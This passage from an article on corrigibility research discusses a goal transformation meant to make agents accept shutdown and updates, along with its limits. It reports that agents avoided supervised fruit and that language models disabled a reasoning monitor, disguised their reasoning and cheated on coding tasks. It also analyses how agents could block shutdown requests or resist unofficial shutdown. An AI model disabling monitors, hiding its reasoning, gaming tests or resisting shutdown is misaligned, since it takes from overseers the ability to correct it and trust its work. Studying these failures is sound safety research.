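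In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Agents that had to accept updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked about 0.3 pieces of it per run, compared with 5 pieces of unsupervised unripe fruit. The transformed agents picked fruit without regard to supervision and accepted nearly all the updates. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but where it was scarce, they accepted only 74% of updates, compared with 95% for the transformed agents.

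Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With instructions based on the transformation, this fell to 1%.

| Model | Disabled the monitor under the original goal | Disabled it under the transformed goal |
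| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% |

The new instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so the fall to 1% mostly shows that the models can follow that instruction. The drop in attempts to disguise their reasoning, from about 17% to 0.1%, is more interesting, since both sets of instructions said that disguise could help the models avoid detection. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal.

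### What the method depends on

Hudson's method avoids managing the news, which the 2015 compensation term did not, but it needs three things to work.

The first is short-sightedness. An agent that cared about later rewards would lose them by shutting down, so if its next reward was worth 10, a bonus of 0.1 wouldn't persuade it to accept shutdown. Short-sightedness also exempts the method from Thornley's third theorem, which applies only to agents with some patience. Thornley expected an agent with no patience to be useless, but Hudson includes a prediction of the long-run results in the reward. The prediction has to be honest, so Hudson suggests making two predictors compete under a joint scoring rule. It is uncertain whether training will produce a short-sighted agent. Hudson considers short-sightedness a reasonable default for neural networks but isn't sure.

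The second requirement is that refusing an update must not lower the agent's payoff. But people who see an agent refuse a shutdown may cut its power. Suppose they would do this before the agent reached its target 40% of the time. Going directly and refusing is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 8, while blocking requests first is still worth 9. The transformed agent gets 8.1 for going directly and 9.1 for blocking, so it blocks the requests even though it would have accepted a shutdown. Its reward depends on what would happen if it refused, so to prevent the blocking, the prediction behind that reward has to leave out people's reaction to a refusal. Such a prediction is hard to learn from experience.

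The third is a working official channel. The agent accepts only updates through designated channels and keeps its original reasons to resist any others. In the first grid experiment, the intended behavior included disabling an unofficial shutdown square. This resistance protects the agent from intruders, but it becomes dangerous if the official channel breaks and the operators have to cut the power. Hudson also warns that whoever controls the channel could redirect the agent to serve private interests.

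The transformation doesn't avoid the conflict between sane bets and weak indifference either. The agent values each action as if it would refuse a shutdown, so it would bet at any odds that it will still be running tomorrow. It can bet sensibly on whether a request will arrive, because requests arrive in the case it imagines. But such a bet gives it a reason to influence whether one arrives. Suppose the agent in the grid holds a bet that pays 3 units if no request comes. Going directly is now worth 10 + 0.5 × 3, or 11.5, and blocking requests first is worth 9 + 3, or 12, so the agent blocks requests to win the bet, even though it has no objection to being shut down.
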